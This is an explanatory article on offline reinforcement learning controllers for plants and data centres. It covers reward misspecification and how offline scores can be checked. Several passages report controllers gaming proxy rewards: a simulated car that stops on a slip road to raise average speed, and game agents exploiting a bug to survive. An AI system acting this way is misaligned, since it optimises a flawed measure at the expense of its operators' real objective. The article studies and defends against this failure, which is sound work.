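Zhan, who led the DeepThermal study, later worked with another team on two server rooms in a Chinese data centre. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, their 2025 paper, describes a controller for the 10 or 11 units that cool each room's air with chilled water. It sets each unit's fan speed and water valve. Here the temperature limits are part of the reward:

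```
reward = constant − β₁ · Σ (fan speed)³
                  − β₂ · Σ ln(1 + exp(aisle temperature − limit))
                  − β₃ · Σ (valve opening)
                  − β₄ · Σ ln(1 + exp(outlet temperature − limit))
```

The aisle temperature is the temperature of the cold air in front of the servers, and the outlet temperature is the temperature of the air leaving the cooling unit. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so a fan running 10% slower uses 27% less power. The logarithmic terms are small well below the limit and rise steadily above it.

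Zhan's team set each weight to 1 divided by the average size of its term in the log. This puts the terms on a similar scale, but it also makes the penalty for reaching the temperature limit smaller if the old controller ran the plant closer to that limit. Suppose temperatures enter in degrees Celsius. If every aisle in the log was 3 °C below the limit, the penalty at the limit is 14 times the average penalty. If every aisle was only 1 °C below, it is 2.2 times the average. The team acknowledges that penalties may not guarantee safety in unusual conditions.

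The logs covered 15 and 20 months but only a narrow range of fan speeds and valve positions, because the old controllers rarely changed their targets. The team chose which controllers to install using "a series of offline policy evaluation tests" and inspections of proposed actions. They published no results from those tests, so the offline scores can't be compared with the live savings. They did publish the model's multi-step prediction errors, but low errors on narrow logs had already misled Luo and colleagues.

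The team also compared methods on a small test installation with 22 servers. Two of the alternatives, including conservative Q-learning, used less energy but performed poorly on the temperature limit. An offline ranking by energy alone could have favoured them.

*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) relies on an offline estimate of how much power slightly warmer water or lower flow would have saved at each ten-minute step in a year of records. Keeping the changes small limits extrapolation. But each step starts from the recorded conditions, so the estimate leaves out how earlier hypothetical changes would have affected later steps. The method also picks the largest predicted saving at each of about 52,000 steps, which favours settings whose savings the model overestimates.

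### A saving of 14 to 21%, but of what

Zhan's team reports live savings of 14 to 21%, measured by the electricity a room's cooling units use as a percentage of the electricity its servers use.

| Units under the new controller | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–6 May | 4.42, 4.32 | 6.03, 6.04 |
| 4 | 7–9 May | 3.62–3.68 | 5.16–5.19 |
| 6 | 23–29 September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
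| All | 11–12 November (A), 30 October–1 November (B) | 3.40 | 4.85 |

The team selected periods with similar server loads. The May comparison is fairly convincing because the ratio fell in both rooms within days. The larger savings in the last row are less certain, since the published percentages match a comparison with 6 May, about six months earlier. New air filters, for example, could have reduced fan power in the meantime.

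In a longer test, the new controller ran four units in Room B for 14 days, and the old one ran them for the next 14. The ratio was lower with the new controller at every server load, and the cold aisles stayed below their 25 °C limit with both. Comparing two consecutive blocks controls for other changes less well than alternating days, as Luo and colleagues did, but together with the May results, this test makes it likely that the new controller reduced fan power.

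The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, but the ratio leaves out the pumps and chillers that supply the water. To check whether these had to work harder, the team compared the pump speed and the temperature of the incoming water before and after the new controller took over. Neither changed noticeably. The servers' heat has to reach the water whichever controller is running, so the chillers' work probably changed little, but the team didn't report the chillers' electricity use.

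The saving is also smaller as a share of all cooling energy. In Room B, it came to about 1.2% of the servers' electricity. Cooling typically takes 30 to 40% of a large data centre's energy, according to the paper. If cooling took 30% here and the servers used the rest, the controller saved a little under 3% of total cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) nevertheless cites the 14–21% simply as energy savings in a production data centre. It also notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

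Khabbazi and Kircher show that an experiment controlling only some of a building's rooms can overstate savings if it measures only those rooms. In their simulated example, the controlled zone costs $1.83 less to heat over five days because it is kept cooler. But it draws heat from the zone next door, which costs $1.21 more to heat, so the building saves only $0.62. They cite a review of 80 field trials in commercial buildings, 46 of which controlled only part of the building. None of the 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings. Zhan's team avoided the problem within each server room by counting the electricity used by all the cooling units, including those still under the old controller.

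## Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

Nobody can calculate a working plant's real objective exactly, so it is hard to tell how much harm a flawed reward has done there. In a simulator, researchers can define the real objective, train a controller on a different reward and measure its performance on both. Two such studies reached almost opposite results. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that plausible proxy rewards often made real performance worse, especially with more capable controllers. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that many controllers trained on zero, random or reversed rewards performed well.

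### Nine plausible proxies

Pan and colleagues used four simulators: self-driving cars among human drivers, a city's restrictions during a Covid epidemic, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards with three kinds of error:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy contains the right quantities but values them wrongly. For example, a traffic reward that should limit both travel time and acceleration gives acceleration too little weight.
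- **Wrong measure.** A different quantity stands in for the objective, such as average speed for travel time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers only part of the area or period that matters. A city that measures speed only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

They then trained neural networks of increasing size on each proxy and checked whether the real reward fell.

| Kind of error | Proxies | Real reward fell | Fell suddenly |
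|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine proxies are too few to show that wrong weights are safer than a wrong measure. In the video game, a proxy with wrong weights looked harmless as network size increased, but longer training lowered the real reward.

The clearest failure occurred in a simulation of cars joining a highway from a slip road. The real objective was short travel times and the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road and left it there. For example, 20 cars might average 22 m/s when everyone merges. If one car waits forever and the other 19 drive at 25 m/s, the average rises to 23.75 m/s, although one driver never arrives. Laidlaw and colleagues later trained a controller on average speed in the same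 traffic simulator, and its penalty under the real objective was about 25 times that of a controller that imitated human driving.

The insulin case shows how a proxy can look more responsible than the real objective. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the real objective, for a patient short of money, was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the real objective and a proxy that emphasized the cost of insulin. Whether health or cost is the proxy depends on whose objective counts, and a plant's owners and its regulator could disagree in the same way.

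### Sudden falls in the real reward

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. They also tried longer training, finer actions and better sensor information. In general, the more capable controllers earned at least as much proxy reward and less real reward. In the traffic simulator, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant while the real reward fell. Adding sensors or allowing smaller valve movements makes a plant controller more capable in the same sense.

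With four of the nine proxies, the real reward dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size, because the controllers' behavior changed. The change can be abrupt when a choice is all-or-nothing, such as whether a car joins the highway. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political cost of restricting people who see no sign of an epidemic.

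Engineers who test a series of small controllers and find no harm can't assume that the next larger one will be safe. Pan and colleagues looked for a warning sign by comparing each controller's action probabilities with those of a small, trusted controller. They had labelled 38 of their 74 controllers as problematic. With average speed as the proxy, the best of three detectors gave a problematic controller a higher warning score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, and the worst did so 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tests.

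Some of the game-playing networks found a bug that held their plane still at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting. All of these networks learned by trying actions in a simulator and receiving the resulting rewards, which a controller trained only on a log can't do.

### Good controllers from meaningless rewards

Li and colleagues took fixed logs from simulated robots and replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. One robot, the hopper, has a single leg and should move forward as fast as possible without falling. Another, the half-cheetah, runs on two legs, and its runs don't end if it falls. The table shows the real performance of controllers trained by one cautious method, ATAC, on a scale where random actions score about 0 and an expert about 100.

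| Log | Average in the log | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre controller | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many different controllers | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre controller | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert controllers | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

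On the first log, controllers trained on each of the three wrong rewards scored more than twice the log's average and beat the controller trained on the true reward. They kept the robot upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps in a run, compared with an average of 457 steps in the log.

The explanation is caution. Like the density penalties in the boiler study, ATAC discourages behaviour that the log doesn't support. Because training looks ahead, the controller avoids unfamiliar actions and also familiar actions that would lead to unfamiliar conditions later. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct" and prove that sufficiently cautious training approximately solves the following problem:

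```
maximise     total recorded reward
subject to   staying within the states and actions in the log
```

If every recorded reward is zero, only the second line matters. In the hopper log, each run stopped when the robot fell, and the researchers removed the final step of the fall. The log contains nothing that happens after a fall, so the only way to stay within the logged data for long is to keep hopping. The robot also performed best in the longest runs. Imitation does less well because it copies individual actions, including some that soon led to a fall.

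### What kind of log this needs

Li and colleagues prove that a controller trained on a wrong reward will be nearly as good as the best one if the log meets two conditions and the training is cautious enough. The log must contain the situations and actions that the best controller would produce. It must also have a *positive bias*, meaning that any controller that stays within the log and scores well on the recorded reward also performs well on the real one. An expert's log has this bias because staying within it means acting like the expert. A log can also have it if bad runs end early, as the hopper's bad runs did.

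The half-cheetah's runs all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. Training on the mediocre log with wrong rewards mostly reproduced the logged controller. The mixed log's average score was 64.4, halfway between the mediocre controller's 40.7 and the expert's 88.1. Training on it with reversed rewards gave 41.0, about the mediocre controller's score. A wrong reward can therefore do harm even when cautious training keeps the robot within the logged behaviour, because it can steer the robot towards the worse half of the log.

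Most plant logs probably resemble the half-cheetah data more than the hopper data, because a historian keeps recording through an upset. A safety shutdown system would cut some bad runs short, but it responds to dangers such as excess pressure. High ammonium in the outflow or carbon monoxide in the flue gas may continue for hours without triggering a shutdown.

Including records from after a failure can also remove the benefit. If the log includes days when a blower was broken, a controller can stay within familiar conditions by keeping the plant in that state. This is why Li and colleagues removed the falling steps from their logs.

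They tried a similar filter on 16 simulated safety tasks, removing every record with a safety violation before training. ATAC then kept violations within the limit on nine tasks, including one exactly at the limit. The best specialized safety method for each task met the limit on only seven. The filter works only if the log identifies the violations. In the aeration tank, where the analyser misses four breaches in five, the filter would remove ten breach hours and leave 40. The remaining hours of low air at high load would all appear free of breaches, so low air would look even better than before.

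### Tuning by the real score

For ATAC, Li and colleagues tried four levels of caution for each log and reward, then chose the one with the best real performance in the simulator. A plant with a meaningless reward would have no measure of real performance to guide that choice. On all five hopper logs, the setting they chose for reversed rewards gave 10 to 100 times less weight to fitting the recorded rewards and transitions than the one they chose for zero rewards. This suggests that training needs more caution when the reward is misleading than when it is uninformative, although the choice rested on only two trial runs per setting.

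Poor performance doesn't prove that a reward is wrong. In the study, conservative Q-learning, a less suitable form of caution, scored 81.4 on a log from a mediocre two-legged walker with the original data and 2.0 with zero rewards. But it scored 2.1 with the true rewards once the researchers had removed the falling steps, so the missing records are enough to explain the failure.

### The same simulators with and without caution

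The two studies differ in several ways. The controllers that gamed plausible proxies had explored freely, while those that did well on absurd rewards had learned only from logs. Laidlaw and colleagues test caution more directly because they kept the simulator and the proxy the same and changed only the penalty for departing from a base controller, which stands in for the logged controller. The table gives the real reward in three of their simulators, with values for traffic and insulin in thousands.

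| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base controller) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty for different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty for different states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Real reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, every controller did far worse than the base. With a penalty that covered states as well as actions, the same flawed proxies led to improvements. In the traffic and insulin simulators, the controllers achieved about 85% of the gain available from training on the real reward, but in the epidemic simulator they achieved only 11%. Penalizing only differences in actions didn't help in the epidemic or insulin simulators. With insulin, slightly smaller doses at each step can eventually push blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

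Laidlaw and colleagues also used the real reward to choose the strength of each penalty, so the table shows what the penalties can achieve when their strength is well chosen. Their controllers learned by running in the simulator. The researchers suggest that methods for learning from logs might also prevent gaming, but leave that question to future work. None of these studies tested a plausible but flawed reward together with a fixed log, which is the combination a plant would usually have.

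None of the experiments by Pan, Laidlaw, Li and their colleagues used an industrial plant. The insulin simulator is the closest, because its controller chooses a dose every five minutes from noisy readings of the past four hours, much as a plant might dose a chemical into a tank. The traffic, epidemic and robot tasks resemble a plant only in that a controller acts repeatedly and its actions have later effects.

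Even so, the results are fairly consistent. A proxy reward can do the most harm when training can reach conditions where it diverges from the real objective. A narrow log and cautious training keep the controller away from many of those conditions. With a wider log, cautious training treats more of them as familiar, so the controller depends more on the reward to tell good behaviour from bad. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse log can even hurt training when no good reward is available.

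This creates a conflict for plants, because OPE needs variety in the log. In the tank example, training on a log with no low air at high load produces candidate B, even though the breach records are incomplete. Adding some hours of low air at high load lets engineers evaluate candidate A, but training can then also produce A, which actually performs worse than the logged controller.

### Proxies that correlate under the old controller

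Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the real reward only under the base controller, because they think designers choose a proxy by imagining normal behaviour and checking whether the proxy tracks the objective there. Average speed passes this test under normal driving, since drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts their definition of reward hacking and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

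The correlation depends on the controller as well as on the two rewards. Pan and colleagues measured it across whole runs of their own networks and found a negative correlation between the rewards for average speed and travel time. The other proxies correlated positively with the real reward, but some still led to gaming. The correlation was lower after training than near the start, though still high. Very high correlations seemed to protect against gaming in these experiments.

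A correlation measured under the logged controller still limits how bad a candidate can be, as long as the candidate stays within the log. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case exactly. They consider every possible real reward that has the given correlation with the proxy, find the one under which the candidate does worst, and train the controller to do as well as possible against it. For any candidate, this gives the limit

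```
real gain / σ_real  ≥  r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)
```

where g is the recorded gain divided by the standard deviation of the recorded reward. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula by Laidlaw and colleagues, with r for the correlation and χ² for the difference between the two controllers.

For the tank, this gives a lower limit of −0.70 on candidate A's real gain and −0.44 on B's, compared with −0.91 and −0.61 from the earlier formula. A's real gain is exactly −0.70, so no fault with the same correlation could distort the judgement of A more than the analyser's does. But the new limit wouldn't help engineers approve more candidates, because both formulas need the same correlation before the limit turns positive. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five simulated environments. They also note that the correlation gives no information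 about states and actions that the reference controller never visits, where the real reward could be arbitrarily bad.

The same problem affects rewards learned from data, for instance by fitting a formula to laboratory results. Laidlaw and colleagues count a learned reward as a correlated proxy if it is accurate in the conditions where the data was collected. Such a reward can have a small average error and still lead to a large loss. Suppose the tank's logged controller used low air in only 1% of high-load hours, and the learned reward is too favourable by 4 in those hours and correct in all others. Its average error over the log is 0.02 an hour. Training on it without a penalty for rare actions would produce candidate A instead of B and lose 1.5 an hour, 75 times the average error.

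### When a good controller has a meaningless score

A controller's good performance in the plant doesn't show that its reward was right. The hopper controller that scored 91.5 does far worse under the reversed reward than the controller that produced the log, so an accurate offline estimate would have been a reason not to install it. With rewards of zero, every controller has a proxy value of zero, so even an error-free OPE estimate couldn't distinguish the best controller from the worst.

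A wrong reward formula becomes harmful if a team keeps it because one controller trained with it ran well. Suppose a boiler's efficiency formula leaves out carbon monoxide, but skilled operators have always supplied plenty of air. A cautious controller trained on their log stays within the range of air they used and runs well, so the team comes to trust the formula. The next year, the plant runs tests with much less air to widen its log, and the team retrains the controller with the same formula. The log now includes low air, which the formula scores higher, so the controller's caution no longer keeps it away from those settings.

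## Checking an offline score against the real objective

The boiler team needs separate evidence about its efficiency formula, and the strongest kind is a new measurement of what the plant actually did in some of the logged hours.

### Re-testing twenty hours

In the invented tank, candidate A always runs the blower on low. It appeared to gain 0.9 an hour over the logged controller because the analyser missed four in five breaches. Suppose an automatic sampler also filled a small bottle every five minutes, and the plant preserved and kept the bottles. A 12-minute breach would show up in at least two of them. The engineers randomly pick 20 of the 100 hours with high load and low air and send those 240 bottles to the laboratory. They assume the records for all other hours are right.

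The correction adds up the errors that the laboratory finds, with each audited hour standing in for the hours nobody audited:

```
corrected value = recorded estimate
                + (1/n) · Σ (Wᵢ / aᵢ) · (verified reward − recorded reward)
```

The sum runs over the audited hours, Wᵢ is the importance weight, and aᵢ is the probability that the engineers would audit that hour, here 0.2. The 100 hours contain 40 missed breaches, so the audit should find about eight, each with a reward 10 lower than recorded. For A, each has a weight of 5 and so counts 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 times, and the correction is 8 × 25 × (−10) ÷ 1,000 = −2.0. This lowers A's value from −1.5 to −3.5. The logged controller's weights are all 1, so its value falls by only 0.4, from −2.4 to −2.8. After both corrections, A scores 0.7 below the logged controller instead of 0.9 above it.

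The number of missed breaches the audit finds varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Each one lowers A's estimated gain by 0.2, so the audit's standard error is about 0.44. The 95% interval for A's gain runs from about −1.6 to 0.2. That rules out the claimed 0.9 but not zero, so the engineers haven't yet shown that A is harmful.

With m audited hours, the standard error is 4 × √(0.24 ÷ m), where 0.24 is the variance (0.4 × 0.6) when 40% of hours have a missed breach. The interval excludes zero when 1.96 standard errors are less than 0.7, which requires 31 audited hours if the audit finds missed breaches in the expected proportion. The 1,000 logged hours are also only a sample of the plant's behavior, and including that uncertainty raises the standard error for 20 audited hours to about 0.51 and the number of audited hours needed to about 62. Auditing all 100 hours would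 still leave a margin of ±0.63.

The engineers can reject A without proving harm, though, and the same 20 hours are enough to settle two other comparisons. Candidate B, which runs high air at high load, gains 0.8 over the logged controller after the correction, with an audit standard error of 0.11. A is worth 1.5 less than B, with an audit standard error of 0.55, so A is clearly worse.

If the audit had found no missed breaches in the 20 hours, the engineers could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of such hours contain one. A's gain would then be overstated by at most 0.56, and most of the recorded 0.9 might be real.

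### Choosing the hours

This approach, which statisticians call *prediction-powered inference*, combines an easily computed score for every record with a correction from a small verified sample. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for it, warns that the usual normal approximation is less accurate when the verified sample is small. For the tank, an exact calculation for eight missed breaches in 20 hours gives an interval of −1.7 to 0.1, so the conclusion doesn't change.

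Which hours the engineers audit matters more. If they had spread the 20 audits over all 1,000 hours, only two audits on average would have covered hours with low air at high load. The standard error would have been about 1.75, with a 44% chance of finding no missed breach. Concentrating the audits on suspect hours avoids this but leaves errors elsewhere undetected. A few audits of other hours would test the assumption that those records are right.

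Engineers might also prefer to audit hours that look suspicious. Suppose they re-test all ten hours with a recorded breach and ten chosen at random from the other 90. They would find about 4.4 missed breaches on average, all among the hours with no recorded breach. Treating the 20 hours as a random sample would suggest that 22% of hours have a missed breach, instead of 40%, and A's estimated gain would be near zero. Weighting each hour by the inverse of its chance of selection gives the right answer, because each of the ten hours with no recorded breach then counts as nine.

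Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study companies that compare customer-service systems using language-model scores and occasional human audits. They prove that if the score's bias differs between systems, no amount of unaudited data is guaranteed to identify the best one, and that averaging selectively audited cases can stay biased even with unlimited audits. Their method directs audits to where the score is least reliable, which cut total costs by about half in simulations compared with uniform auditing.

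The tank is simple because actions in one hour don't affect later hours. When they do, an audit has to verify whole runs. In *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2020) study a two-stage version in medicine, where someone has to read doctors' notes to find the true outcome. They predict the outcome from diagnostic codes and similar proxies, use a small set of verified records to remove bias from the predictions, and calculate a doubly robust estimate. They show that this estimate is at least as precise as one from the verified records alone, even if the prediction model is wrong. The verified patients must be a random sample, and doctors must have had some chance of choosing each treatment.

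### Gaps that depend on the missing value

Where a log has blanks instead of wrong rewards, Wei and colleagues fill them in from the next recorded state.

Suppose a probe further down the channel reads high in the hour after 80% of breaches and after 20% of hours without one. The reward is −11 with a breach and −1 without. Breaches occur in 10% of the hours with a recorded reward and in 50% of the hours where the reward is blank. An ordinary regression on the recorded hours predicts −4.1 after a high reading and −1.3 after a low one. The blank hours have equal numbers of high and low readings, so the regression gives them an average reward of −2.7, while the true average is −6.

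Wei and colleagues instead look for fill-in values that give the right average for each possible reward. They call the rule that assigns these values a *bridge function*. In this example, it has to satisfy two equations:

```
0.8 · high + 0.2 · low = −11     (after a breach)
0.2 · high + 0.8 · low = −1      (after no breach)
```

The solution is −14.3 for a high reading and 2.3 for a low one. No real hour could have a value of 2.3, but these values give the correct average of −6 over the blank hours.

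This works only if the 80% and 20% rates also hold in the blank hours, which is why the method limits what may cause a gap. The probe must also separate good hours from bad ones reasonably well. If it read high after 55% of breaches and 45% of other hours, the fill-in values would be −56 and 44, and a few chance readings could swing the estimate. The paper's error bound also assumes that the candidate's choices become more and more like the logged controller's as a run goes on, but A's choices never do.

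In simulations with 20%, 40% and 80% of rewards missing, the method had the smallest error of the five that Wei and colleagues compared. It also stayed close to the full-data estimate on records of 13,943 sepsis patients. But the researchers deleted those rewards themselves, using a rule they chose, so the test doesn't show how often real gaps meet the method's assumptions.

The method wouldn't help with the tank's analyser, because the analyser records "no breach" when it misses a breach, rather than leaving a blank to fill. Treating every "no breach" as a blank wouldn't work either, because the method needs every reward level to appear sometimes, and the log would then contain no recorded reward for an hour without a breach.

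### Scoring under every plausible reward

If there are no bottles to re-test, the engineers can still work out how wrong the reward would have to be to change their decision. They can start by splitting the score into its parts. A's recorded gain of 0.9 is an energy saving of 1.3 minus a penalty of 0.4 for extra breaches. The gain therefore disappears if the penalty for extra breaches should be 3.25 times as large, either because the analyser misses breaches or because the penalty for each one is set too low. The split also shows that A's recorded breaches are five times as frequent as the logged controller's, which can't be seen from the total.

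The next step is to calculate the gain for every plausible combination of penalty and miss rate. The table shows these gains for A, with the recorded breach rate fixed at 10% of hours with low air at high load.

| Penalty for a breach | Analyser catches all breaches | Catches two in five | Catches one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −2.7 |

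B's gain is at least 0.35 in all nine cases, so it stays positive even after allowing for the log's sampling error of about ±0.1 for B. A's gain is positive in only six cases. This doesn't mean A has a two-in-three chance of being an improvement, because the engineers chose the cases, which may be far from equally likely.

That choice is the weak point of the method. A team that wants to install A could leave out the bottom row, and a team that includes unrealistically high penalties or miss rates may reject every candidate. The engineers should therefore agree on the ranges with the plant's owners, and preferably its regulator, before anyone sees the scores. The ranges also cover only the errors the engineers have thought of, so a range of ammonium penalties won't reveal that a candidate emits more nitrous oxide.

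### Changed conditions and hidden causes

Ranges can also cover changes in the plant itself. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let the probability of each next state be up to Λ times higher or lower than in the log, then calculate the candidate's best and worst possible values. Λ = 1 means no change. The worst case uses a modified version of the target in fitted Q evaluation:

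```
target = r + γ · [ (1/Λ) · average future value
                 + (1 − 1/Λ) · average over the worst 1/(Λ+1) of outcomes ]
```

In the tank example, high load follows half the time. With Λ = 2, the worst case puts half the weight on the ordinary average and half on the worst third of outcomes, which all have high load. This raises the probability of high load to 75% and lowers B's value from −2.0 to −2.5.

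The same calculation can allow for hidden causes. In the warm-water example, the log showed breaches in 10% of the hours with low air at high load, but A's true rate was 20%. Applying Λ = 2 to the breaches gives a worst-case rate of 20%. However, the engineers could not have chosen 2 from that log alone, and would have needed someone who knew about the water temperature.

Cautious assumptions make the ranges wide. With Λ = 2 applied to the load, B's worst value is −2.5 and the logged controller's best recorded value is −2.2, so the ranges overlap. Yet B would beat the logged controller by at least 0.1 under any single load pattern that Λ = 2 allows, because both would face the same load. To compare two controllers, engineers should therefore bound the difference between them directly.

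Bennett and colleagues also tried their method on a simulator of sepsis treatment, where policy values range from 0 to 1. The estimated worst-case value of one treatment policy was 0.532 at Λ = 1, 0.515 at Λ = 2 and 0.338 at Λ = 4. The last figure would imply very high mortality, and they say it is unclear whether the changes allowed at Λ = 4 are realistic.

Without any limit on hidden causes, the range is wider still. Suppose operators chose low air in 20% of high-load hours and breaches occurred in 10% of those. If they had always chosen low air, the breach rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 82%, because nobody knows what low air would have done in the other 80%. This range is almost useless for approving A, but it could rule out a simulator that predicts a 90% breach rate. Taufiq derives bounds for sequences of decisions that hold whatever the hidden causes are. He uses them to find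 false predictions in digital twins, which are simulators of specific real systems.

These bounds on the plant's behaviour do not correct the reward, which Bennett and colleagues assume is known. Even at Λ = 4 for the load, A's worst value under the recorded reward is about −1.9, whereas its real value is −3.5 with no change in the load.

### Comparing two reward formulas

A team may have two candidate reward formulas, such as boiler efficiency with and without a term for carbon monoxide, and want to know whether they would favour different controllers. Subtracting one reward from the other can mislead, because the difference can be large even when both formulas rank controllers the same way. For example, doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. So does adding a term that raises the reward when the plant enters a better state and lowers it by the same amount when the plant leaves,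 with suitable discounting. Engineers often add such progress terms to speed up training.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes DARD, a distance between two reward functions that doesn't change when either is rescaled or has progress terms added. For each logged transition, DARD adjusts both rewards using the rewards of nearby transitions, which cancels the progress terms. It then measures how well the adjusted rewards correlate. An earlier method, EPIC, makes the adjustment using random pairs of states, many of which could never follow one another. DARD uses a model of the system to pick transitions that could happen, so it mostly avoids evaluating a learned reward on impossible ones.

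One test of DARD and EPIC, two measures of the distance between reward functions, used a simulated robot arm and two learned rewards. Controllers trained on the first reward scored 82.3, about the same as with the true reward, while those trained on the second scored 32.8. With data from random actions, DARD correctly placed the first reward closer to the true one than the second (0.050 against 0.064), while EPIC wrongly placed it farther away (0.182 against 0.165). But the two DARD distances were close together despite the large difference in scores, and they rose to 0.184 and 0.251 with data from an expert controller, so a plant couldn't safely adopt a fixed cut-off for DARD distance.

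DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward, as Wulfe and colleagues found with short time steps and smooth rewards. Many plants with slow processes and a decision every few minutes fit this description. DARD also needs an accurate model of the plant, which can rarely be learned from logs that cover a narrow range of operation.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object in *STARC* (2023) that DARD does not guarantee a limit on how much performance a team could lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. Their own family of distances gives upper and lower limits on the worst loss. In the version described in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank controllers almost identically when the distance is near 0 and in almost opposite order when it is near 1.

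The distance between the tank's recorded and real rewards is easy to work out because the blower doesn't affect the next hour's load, so only the advantage of low air over high air at each load matters. That advantage is 2 at low load and 1 at high load under the recorded reward, and 2 and −3 under the real one. The vectors (2, 1) and (2, −3) have a correlation of 0.12 in the STARC sense and a distance of 0.66. Two unrelated rewards would be 0.71 apart. The rewards' correlation in the log was higher, at 0.49, because low air at high load was uncommon.

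This calculation uses the real reward, which the engineers don't have. They can compare only formulas they can compute, and two that rely on the same faulty analyser may be very close to each other.

### An indicator kept out of the reward

The engineers can also set aside a measurement before training and use it only to judge the finished candidate. They reweight the measurement's logged values the same way as the reward. For the boiler with too little air, carbon monoxide would be a good choice if the efficiency formula leaves it out. Oxygen would be a poor choice because the formula uses it. The log still has to contain the candidate's actions, and the withheld instrument shouldn't have the same faults as the instruments used to calculate the reward.

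A withheld indicator becomes less useful the more the team uses it. If the engineers discard every candidate that fails and train more until one passes, they are using the indicator to select a candidate, so they need a new indicator for the final check.

The closest published protocol comes from the evaluation of language models. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adjust an automatic score to match a small set of trusted scores, then test whether each candidate's adjusted score is right on average. If a candidate fails, they redo its adjustment or report no value for it. In a test with five systems, the check caught one designed to be unhelpful, whose adjusted score was 0.31 too high. Without the adjustment, the 95% intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. Reweighting old records ranked the systems with close to chance accuracy, even when the effective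 sample size was above 80% of the number of records.

Landesberg and Narayan could run every candidate and score its fresh answers, which at a plant would require a live trial. Their trusted scores also came from a stronger language model, so the study shows how well the method recovers that model's scores, not human judgement.

### If the audit is so good, why keep the proxy?

A team with trustworthy audits still benefits from keeping the proxy, because the proxy is accurate about the cost of electricity and about hours without breaches. In the tank, 20 fully verified hours picked at random from the log would give A's gain a standard error of about 2.3, compared with 0.51 for the 20 targeted audits combined with the recorded rewards. To match that precision with random hours alone, the engineers would have to verify about 400 hours, or 4,800 bottles instead of 240.

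The objection is stronger when verification is cheap. Testing the bottles from all 100 suspect hours might cost less than the staff time for a complicated statistical analysis, and a plant that can afford the tests should run them. Usually a plant can't run them, because it kept no bottles or because the true outcome, such as damage to a boiler tube, takes months to appear. Ao and colleagues assume that a human check costs $0.20 and an automatic score costs $0.01, but this ratio is of little use for estimating the cost of laboratory work at a plant.

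An audit cannot cover actions that are absent from the log. If the logged controller had never used low air at high load, there would be no bottles from those conditions to test. Every audited hour could come back correct and the weighted estimate for A would stay at −1.0, but the audit would not have checked half of what A does. Evidence about that half has to come from a model with known physics or from a cautious trial on the plant.

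### What a report should state before the controller runs

A single score with a confidence interval leaves out most of what the owners need to know. A report on the tank could give the following figures, with all gains measured per hour against the logged controller.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded gain | 0.9 ± 0.32 | 0.4 ± 0.12 |
| From energy / from breaches | +1.3 / −0.4 | +0.3 / +0.1 |
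| Share of its behaviour that the log covers | 100% | 100% |
| Effective sample size | 286 hours | 615 hours |
| Gain after 20 audited hours | −0.7 ± 1.0 | 0.8 ± 0.26 |
| Lowest gain in the agreed range | −2.7 | 0.35 |

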